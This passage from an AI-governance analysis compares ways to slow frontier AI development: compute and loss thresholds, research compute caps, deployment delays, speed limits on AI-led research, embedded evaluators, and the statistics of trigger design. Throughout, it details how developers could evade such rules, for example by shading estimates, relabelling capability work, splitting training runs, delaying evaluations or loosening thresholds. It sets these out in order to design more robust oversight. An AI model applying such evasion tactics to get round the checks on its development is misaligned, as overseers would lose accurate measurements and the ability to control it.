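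He also doubted that anyone knows, or will soon know, how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume. This makes the milestone the most vulnerable part of the proposal. Competitors have good reason to watch one another for breaches of the limit. But once they have all stopped, they all want to start again, and each gains if the group accepts weak evidence that monitoring has improved. Someone with no stake in resuming should therefore decide whether the industry has met the milestone, and should agree on the test before anyone reaches the limit.

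Manheim agreed that a rule covering only pretraining was fundamentally insufficient, and would have started by halting all training until developers agreed on rules. Larsen and colleagues assessed a simple version, in which nobody trains a model with a lower loss for at least a few months, and concluded that it would be good but weaker than other proposals.

### Compute thresholds that have aged

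Governments already use training compute as an industry-wide measure. The EU's threshold is 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and California's Senate Bill 53 covers models above 10<sup>26</sup>. Both thresholds were meant to identify the most advanced models.

Training-compute thresholds now identify frontier models less well. Kaplan reports that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and that public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high. He attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. If efficiency triples each year, a model that needed 10<sup>26</sup> operations can be matched with 10<sup>25</sup> about two years later. A fixed threshold therefore becomes less effective even if no developer tries to evade it.

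Deliberate avoidance, by contrast, requires a developer to react to the rule. A company might stop a training run at 0.95 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, divide the work between two models that it later combines, or have a large model generate training data for a smaller one. Kaplan's figures do not show that Anthropic did any of this. Companies also limit computation to save money, and "most" implies that some models may have exceeded the threshold. If a law places duties on a company once any of its models exceeds the threshold, the company gains little by keeping the others below it.

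Detailed records could help distinguish ageing from avoidance. If the threshold is ageing, models should appear at many levels below it, and the computation needed for a given ability should fall steadily before and after the law. Developers avoiding the threshold should end training runs just short of it, or suddenly change how they count or divide their runs after the law passes. With so few models to compare, developers' internal planning documents would be more informative than these patterns.

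Ageing and avoidance also need different remedies. A regulator can correct for ageing by lowering the threshold on a fixed schedule, but a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> that fell by a factor of three each year would reach about 4 × 10<sup>23</sup> in five years and cover far more developers. To deter avoidance, a regulator would need to count all the computation that contributes to a model, including later training and the generation of data by other models. Lowering the threshold would not help against a company that divides its training runs, because the company could divide them further.

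A loss limit measures the result of pretraining, so unlike a compute threshold, it would automatically allow less compute as pretraining becomes more efficient. But it would become less effective as developers rely more on later training, whereas a compute threshold can at least count the compute used there.

### Caps on research compute

Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Some researchers would therefore limit how much compute a company uses to make AI more capable, no matter how many models it trains. This was Stein-Perlman's preferred way to slow AI development.

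*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how such a cap might work. The company logs every job on its chips, converts the hours on different chips into a common unit, and classifies each job by whether it improves capabilities. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor checks them. In the paper's example, capabilities research takes 64% of a company's compute before the cap and about 20% afterwards. Much of the difference goes to serving customers, so the company would still earn money from its chips.

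In a post introducing the plan, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay runaway AI progress by about a year. They think a year would probably not be enough to make that progress safe, and they would use the time to set up a stronger policy.

A percentage cap also loosens as the company buys chips. If its total compute tripled each year, after about 16 months 15% of the total would be as much compute as the original 64%. A cap in chip-hours would avoid this, although better algorithms would still let the company do more with each hour.

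#### What counts as capability work

A cap on capability research gives developers a reason to relabel it. For example, an experiment that makes a model better at following instructions could count as safety work, product development or capability research. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) say the definition must be one that reasonable experts would mostly agree on, and must ensure that a cap slows progress even if companies relabel their work.

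Counting everything an AI company does would meet both requirements, but it would also restrict safety research and customers' access. Westover and Sheffield therefore exclude some activities. In doubtful cases they prefer to count harmless work as capability research, because exempting actual capability research would create a loophole. They also disregard work that uses little computation. If auditors cannot apply the exclusions reliably, Westover and Sheffield would drop the ones for narrow safety work and narrow product development.

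Dean and Larsen worry most about misclassified work and research done on computers outside the audited system. Either could happen without an explicit lie. They acknowledge that their basic method would fail if a company were under strong pressure to cheat, but argue that additional measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of the company's total compute, a company reporting 15% could be using 21%.

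One proposed check is for the company to publish descriptions of about 30 supposedly harmless projects in each fortnightly report, chosen at random in proportion to the compute they use. A mislabelled project that used 1% of the compute in that category would have about a 26% chance of appearing in any one report, but a 98% chance of appearing at least once in six months. Readers would still have to recognise it from the company's own description.

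Dean and Larsen recommend including the disclosures in a company's framework under California law, then moving them to financial filings or another channel with real liability. This might help, since Anthropic was more forthcoming about its research threshold in its share prospectus than in its newsroom.

Larsen and Dean would start this kind of cap on a fixed date instead of tying it to a trigger, so developers would have no capability test to game. But developers who think the danger is distant would have to accept the full burden immediately, and conditional commitments were meant to avoid disagreement over how soon the danger will arrive. A compromise would be to begin the audited disclosures now and impose the cap only if a later trigger is met. Auditors would then gain experience before companies had much reason to deceive them.

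### Deployment delays

Stein-Perlman's second choice was a deployment lag, which makes a developer wait before using a new model. The aim is to slow the cycle in which each model helps build the next, so the delay has to cover internal use as well as sales.

How much this helps depends on how useful the new model is. Suppose its successor would take 12 months to build with the old model, and the new model doubles the speed of research. Without a delay, the developer finishes in 6 months. With a three-month delay, it does three months' work at the old speed and the remaining nine months' work in four and a half, finishing in 7.5 months. A three-month wait has therefore bought only six weeks. In general,

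time gained = length of delay × (1 − 1/s)

where s is the speed-up from the new model. If the new model made research five times as fast, the same three-month delay would gain 2.4 months. A delay is therefore most effective when AI is accelerating research the most, without anyone having to measure the acceleration.

A developer could evade the delay to internal deployment by using the new model on chips that nobody monitors. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that even rules that do not mention compute, including such delays, need audited compute records for this reason. The developer might also describe ordinary research use as testing, or train an older model on the new one's answers and keep using the older one. The rule would need to define when a model counts as new and how much testing is allowed during the wait.

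### Speed limits on AI-led research

Dario Amodei proposed a more direct approach in his essay of 30 November. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that one of Amodei's principles for legislation is a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their successors with little human direction.

A speed limit targets the danger more closely than a limit on loss or compute. But it has the same main measurement problem as Anthropic's own research threshold, where the result depended heavily on METR's assumptions. A developer allowed to choose among those assumptions could usually stay under the limit.

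A developer could also evade a limit on the rate of progress by delaying its official evaluations. Suppose the law allows 20 points of progress a year on some capability index, and a developer gains 30 points in 12 months. If it waits another six months before officially scoring its best model, it will have recorded 30 points in 18 months, exactly the permitted rate, even though its researchers could have been using the model during the delay. The gain should therefore be dated from when the model first becomes available to anyone in the company, which outsiders could verify only from internal records.

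A limit on AI's share of the research work could also be gamed. A developer could assign a person to approve each of an AI system's decisions with a click, then report the work as human-led. The limit would need to count work as human-led only if reviewers spent real time on the decisions and sometimes rejected them.

### Several measures and evaluators inside the company

Kaplan instead suggested combining measures of a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. oaoage reports that Anthropic intends to share data with OpenAI and others. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies also publish how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how they divide their compute.

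Several measures are harder to game than one if they capture different things. A developer that moved its effort from pretraining to reinforcement learning would escape a limit on loss, but its capability score and compute records would still change. How the measures are combined matters as much as which ones are chosen. If a developer must stop only when every measure crosses its threshold, it can avoid stopping by distorting just one. Requiring it to stop when any measure crosses would force it to distort them all, but would also cause more false alarms. With three independent measures that each give a false alarm 10% of the time, at least one would do so 27% of the time.

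With more measures, a company also has more results to choose from when deciding which to emphasise. Anthropic's plan partly addresses this by placing evaluators from several outside organisations within the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. The evaluators would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor the measures. Amodei would require similar access by law.

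An embedded evaluator could detect many tricks that an outside reader would miss, such as a training stage with a misleading name, a model that researchers use before its official date, or a handicap that later training removes. But access does not resolve every disagreement. METR found that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to combine it.

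Under a voluntary plan, the company sets the conditions that determine how independent its evaluators are. If Anthropic chooses the evaluators, can end their access and controls what they publish, an evaluator who expects to return has a reason to avoid embarrassing it. A law could have a public body appoint evaluators for fixed terms and guarantee their right to report whether the company has crossed a limit.

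That report would not have to reveal commercial secrets, because an industry-wide limit requires little more than a yes or no from each company. Evaluators could keep a private collection of text, test every company's models on it after each stage of training, and publish only whether the loss per character had fallen below the limit. This would make results comparable across companies and remove the developer's control over the test. The evaluators would still have to run capability tests on the finished model, because no measurement of loss could have distinguished GPT-4o from o3.

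## A worked comparison of trigger designs

Even when everyone measures honestly, whether a trigger fires depends largely on where the threshold is set and how many measurements are taken. In an invented example, a developer promises stronger safeguards once its AI is improving at twice its old rate, a condition similar to Anthropic's research threshold. We assume that a true rate of twice the old one is dangerous and 1.3 times is harmless.

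The numbers are illustrative. Estimates of the speed are normally distributed around the true value, with a standard deviation of 0.4. An error of this size is realistic, since the 95% interval in METR's main analysis of Anthropic implies a standard deviation of about 0.33, before adding uncertainty about the choice of method.

If the trigger fires when the estimate reaches a threshold T, and the true speed is μ, then

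chance of firing = Φ((μ − T) / 0.4)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z.

### Sharp thresholds and buffers

With a sharp threshold at 2.0, a true speed of 2.0 triggers the response with probability Φ(0), or 50%. The harmless speed of 1.3 triggers it with probability Φ(−1.75), or about 4%. The developer rarely responds needlessly but misses half the cases that just reach the dangerous level.

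A buffer that lowers the threshold to 1.6 raises the chance that the trigger fires at the dangerous speed to Φ(1), about 84%, and the chance of a false alarm at the harmless speed to Φ(−0.75), about 23%. If one developer in ten is at the dangerous speed and the rest are at the harmless one, the buffer is worthwhile when a missed trigger is at least five times as harmful as a false alarm. If half are at the dangerous speed, it is worthwhile when a missed trigger is at least about half as harmful as a false alarm.

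False alarms accumulate when a developer tests often. With four tests a year and unrelated errors, a harmless developer would set off the sharp trigger in 15% of years and the buffered one in 64%. But with four tests, the sharp trigger would also catch a developer at 2.0 in 94% of years. Buffers therefore matter most when tests are rare, or when the response cannot wait for the next test.

Anthropic's 2025 bioweapon rule required safeguards unless the company could show that a model fell well short of the threshold. This created a buffer that depended on the uncertainty. Suppose the developer in the example must show with 95% confidence that its speed is below 2.0. With a measurement error of 0.4, its estimate must be below 2.0 − 1.645 × 0.4, or 1.34. This trigger fires 95% of the time when the true speed is 2.0, but also 46% of the time when it is 1.3. If the developer halves its measurement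 error, the limit rises to 1.67 and the trigger fires only 3% of the time at 1.3. The developer therefore benefits from measuring more accurately, but it also benefits from understating its error, so someone else should estimate the error.

### Combining measures

A second measure can catch cases that the first one misses. Suppose the response begins when either of two independent measures passes 2.0. At a true speed of 2.0, both read below the threshold with probability 0.5 × 0.5, so the trigger fires 75% of the time. At 1.3, both read below it with probability 0.96 × 0.96, so false alarms rise only to about 8%.

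The gain is smaller if the measures tend to be wrong together, for example because both use the same outdated tests. When the errors have correlation ρ, the chance of firing at 2.0 is

3/4 − arcsin(ρ) / 2π

A correlation of 0.5 reduces the detection rate from 75% to 67%, and a correlation of 0.8 reduces it to 60%. The false alarm rate falls only slightly, to about 7% and 6% respectively.

Shared errors are common in studies of AI and research speed. METR criticised the framing of Anthropic's staff survey and its coarse answer options, and a second survey with the same questions would repeat both faults. METR's own trial of how AI affects programmers' speed had similar problems. In a February update, METR (2026) reported that cutting pay from $150 to $50 an hour had probably affected which programmers took part, and that time records were unreliable for those running several AI agents at once.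 A larger sample would not fix either problem. Such biases can lower a reading, as shading does, even when no one is cheating.

Averaging the two measures works better than the either-measure rule if their errors are independent and nobody manipulates the measures. The standard deviation of the average is 0.4/√2, or 0.28. With a threshold of 1.7, the average fires 86% of the time at 2.0 and 8% at 1.3, so it catches more dangerous cases with the same number of false alarms. But a developer that controls one measure can lower the average. If it understates that measure by 1.0, the average fires only 24% of the time at 2.0, while the either-measure rule still fires 50% of the time. Averaging therefore suits measures that outsiders control.

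The measures must also estimate the same quantity. Suppose a rule fires when either overall progress or researchers' output reaches 2.0. Judging by Kwa's July estimate for Anthropic, output alone would have triggered it, although output has to rise much more than twofold before progress doubles. Measures of different dangers, such as research acceleration and the ability to evade monitoring, also need separate thresholds, so that a low reading on one does not cancel a high reading on the other.

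Averaging results over time has a different drawback: it delays the response in a fast-moving field. The US Federal Reserve tests whether large banks could survive a severe recession and uses the results to set how much capital they need. In September 2026 it voted 6–1 to average each bank's results over two years (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The Fed expects its changes to make the requirements about 50% less volatile (鲍, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*). But if an AI developer's speed rises from 1.6 to 2.0 between two tests, the average is only 1.8. AI evaluators would do better to average several measurements taken at the same time.

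### What shading does to each design

A developer could plausibly lower its estimate by 0.2, perhaps just by leaving out recent internal models. Mowshowitz noted that including them raised an estimate for Anthropic by about that much. If the true speed is 2.2, lowering the estimate by 0.2 reduces the sharp trigger's chance of firing from Φ(0.5), about 69%, to 50%.

Now suppose the response grows evenly from zero at 1.5 to full strength at 2.5. A reading of 2.2 requires 70% of the full response, and shading that reading to 2.0 lowers the requirement to 50%.

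The percentages in the table are each design's chance of firing, except in the last row, which shows the average response as a share of the full response. That row has 65% at a speed of 2.2, instead of 70%, because measurement error pushes some readings above 2.5, where the response can't grow.

| Design | True speed 1.3 | True speed 2.0 | True speed 2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One measure, threshold 2.0 | 4% | 50% | 69% |
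| One measure, threshold 1.6 | 23% | 84% | 93% |
| Developer must show 95% confidence that speed is below 2.0 | 46% | 95% | 98% |
| Either of two independent measures passes 2.0 | 8% | 75% | 90% |
| Average of two independent measures, threshold 1.7 | 8% | 86% | 96% |
| Graded response from 1.5 to 2.5 | 8% | 50% | 65% |

If a developer at 2.2 lowers every measurement by 0.2, its result moves from the last column to the second-to-last. On average, this weakens the sharp trigger and the graded response by about the same amount, because measurement error already blurs the sharp threshold.

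The two designs differ more in how often the developer has to cheat. Under the sharp threshold, a developer that sees its result first needs to shade only readings between 2.0 and 2.2, which occur 19% of the time, and it escapes the whole response each time it does so. Under the graded response, it must shade almost every reading to avoid at most a fifth of the response each time. Shading more often gives outsiders more chances to notice.

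A graded response also makes small differences near the threshold matter less. At a reading of 1.97, like the one implied by Anthropic's private report, the sharp trigger would require nothing, while the graded one would require 47% of the full response.

More accurate tests can make shading more powerful. If the standard deviation were only 0.1, an honest developer at 2.2 would set off the sharp trigger 98% of the time, but one that shaded by 0.2 would set it off only 50% of the time. Developers that improve their tests should therefore also accept more outside checking.

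Lowering the threshold by 0.2 would exactly cancel shading of 0.2. Qiu and Shan (2025), in *Multi-dimensional Test Design*, support such a buffer in a model where candidates must pass two tests and the examiner's priority is to reject everyone unqualified. In that model, the tests should be stricter than the true requirements if candidates can only fake their results, but should match the requirements if candidates can genuinely improve. Strict tests also reject some qualified candidates, just as a threshold of 1.8 would give an honest developer at 1.3 a false alarm about 11% of the time instead of 4%. Making shading harder is better where possible, because a buffer also burdens developers that don't shade.

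### Who measures

Outside measurement makes shading harder and the result more credible. In Europe, governments over the deficit limit made less biased forecasts where an independent institution published forecasts of its own. But an evaluator with limited access may be less accurate. Suppose an outsider's estimates have a standard deviation of 0.6. At a true speed of 2.2, the outsider would set off the sharp trigger 63% of the time, compared with 50% for a developer that shades by 0.2. At 1.3, the outsider would cause a false alarm 12% of the time, compared with 1% for the developer.

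Better access reduces this error but can make the evaluator more dependent on the developer. According to Bot Mutiny, METR acknowledged that criticising Anthropic's redactions could affect its future access to companies. One member of its team had also declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Midway through the study, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion on it. A contract that fixes the study's scope and guarantees access until the study ends would prevent a developer from dropping an inconvenient check.

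*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends thresholds specific enough that several evaluators with the same resources would reach the same decision. A developer could test a threshold by giving a second evaluator the same data. Agreement would suggest that the first evaluator had not chosen a convenient method, although both could still be wrong if the developer's data were misleading.

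### Published or hidden thresholds

Publishing a threshold lets others check whether the promise is kept, and evidence from short trading halts suggests that hiding it would do little to stop people from rushing to act before it is reached. It is harder to decide how much to reveal about the test, because a developer that knows the exact tasks can train its model to fail them.

Bank regulators face the same choice. *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2020) quotes a warning from Daniel Tarullo, a former Fed governor, that full disclosure would let banks take risks in areas the test measured poorly. A later paper with the same title, by Leitner and Williams (2023), shows that secrecy may lead banks to avoid socially useful investments for fear of failing a test they can't see. Making the test easier solves this problem, but some disclosure may still be better, for example if banks have a strong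 appetite for risk.

An AI developer facing a secret biology test might similarly avoid training its model on harmless medical research. The developer could keep a smaller buffer if the test were easier to predict, so it should know which abilities the test covers, while an outside evaluator keeps the exact tasks secret. The evaluator can publish the tasks once it has replaced them, so that others can check whether the test was fair.

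The Fed has moved towards disclosure and now invites public comment every year on its stress test scenarios and on major changes to its models. Banking groups had sued for more influence over the rules. Michael Barr, the only governor to vote against the changes, warned that they would significantly weaken the tests. Outside comments can expose mistakes in a test, but the companies that take it have the most expertise and the most to gain from making it easier. An AI evaluator that accepts advice from the companies it tests should publish that advice.

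### Automatic or discretionary response

An automatic response is usually more credible than a discretionary one, but it gives the developer more reason to manipulate the reading, because the reading alone determines whether the response happens. A developer with discretion has less reason to falsify the reading, because it can report the true one and argue that it doesn't matter. Outsiders may find a biased judgement harder to prove than a false number.

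Measurement quality affects which trigger design is better. The table reuses the earlier example of automatic pauses, in which one model in ten is dangerous and executives dismiss every false alarm but skip 40% of the necessary pauses. Here, every dangerous model's reading is centred on 2.0 and every harmless model's on 1.3.

| Measurement | Average harm, automatic response | Average harm, executives decide |
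|---|---|---|
| One measure, threshold 1.6 | 11.8 | 11.4 |
| Average of two measures, threshold 1.7 | 7.6 | 11.3 |

With one measure, responding automatically and letting executives decide work almost equally well. Adding a second measure greatly reduces the harm when the response is automatic but barely helps when executives decide, because they still skip many of the necessary pauses.

When only a poor measure is available, an automatic pause that an outside panel can review works best if it starts as a short hold on new releases. The developer loses little from a short hold, so it has less reason to manipulate the first reading, but it may try to influence the panel. Publishing the panel's reasons would make the panel harder to influence.

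### Release conditions

A response can begin correctly but end too early because of measurement error. Suppose a developer's true speed stays at 2.2, and the developer may stop the response whenever a quarterly reading falls below 2.0. Each reading has a 31% chance of falling below 2.0, so the chance that at least one of four does is 77%. If the threshold is 1.6 instead, the chance over four readings is 24%. If two consecutive readings must fall below 1.6, it is about 1%.

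This precaution prolongs false alarms. A harmless developer at 1.3 would have to wait at least six months, and only 60% of such developers would pass both of the first two tests. A long wait gives a developer more reason to avoid triggering the response, by shading or by changing the rule.

The measured speed is also misleading if the response itself slows research. A developer that paused its research would soon record a low speed, even if its models and safeguards had not changed. In that case, the release condition should be that the safeguards work, which an outsider can test directly.

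A fixed end date makes a response more believable, but the safeguards may not be ready by then. A compromise is to set a date for an outside evaluator to decide whether the safeguards work. If the evaluator has not confirmed by that date that they do, the response continues and the evaluator must explain what is missing. The developer then knows when it will get an answer but can't end the response just by waiting.

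### Who may amend the rule, and with what notice

Raising the threshold from 2.0 to 2.2 has the same effect as under-reporting every reading by 0.2. For a developer at 2.2, either change reduces the trigger's chance of firing from 69% to 50%. Amending the rule is safer for the developer because nobody has to report a false number. Congress relaxed its deficit targets this way, and Anthropic made its research threshold harder to meet while its research was speeding up.

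Requiring advance notice makes such changes less useful. Suppose a developer's speed is 1.7 and rising by 0.1 a month, so it will reach the threshold of 2.0 in three months. If the developer can raise the threshold to 2.5 immediately, it delays the response by five months. If looser rules take effect only after six months, the old threshold still applies when its speed reaches 2.0. In general, the notice period must be longer than the period over which the developer can privately foresee its own results. California's disclosure rule requires developers to tell outsiders about a change but does not delay it.

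The Fed's new averaging rule takes effect in 2028 so that the average will include only results from models the public has had a chance to comment on. An AI company could likewise wait until outsiders had reviewed a new test before letting its results end a response.

A long notice period would also keep a bad rule in force. An outside panel could approve an urgent correction sooner, but the developer should not be able to approve its own. Stricter rules could take effect immediately, but a developer that can tighten a rule in a day and needs six months to loosen it may hesitate to tighten it, or may write rules so vague that it never needs to amend them. Letting the developer adopt a stricter rule for a trial period, with an end date announced at the start, would reduce that hesitation.

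Evaluators should not change the test freely either. In *Dynamic Test Design*, Cetemen and Dilmé (2026) study an employer who tests a worker on probation while the worker may manipulate the results. An employer who can commit to a plan keeps the test the same throughout, even when almost certain of the worker's quality. Without that commitment, the employer either decides correctly after a costly delay or decides immediately and risks a mistake. The worker's quality never changes in the paper, whereas AI capabilities change quickly. Evaluators will therefore have to update their tests between AI models, but they can still keep the test fixed while assessing any one of them.

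When a developer changes the measure, it should report results under both the old and new methods for at least the next two assessments. Chile's old and new methods gave projected deficits that differed by almost 1% of GDP, which nobody could have seen from the new figure alone.
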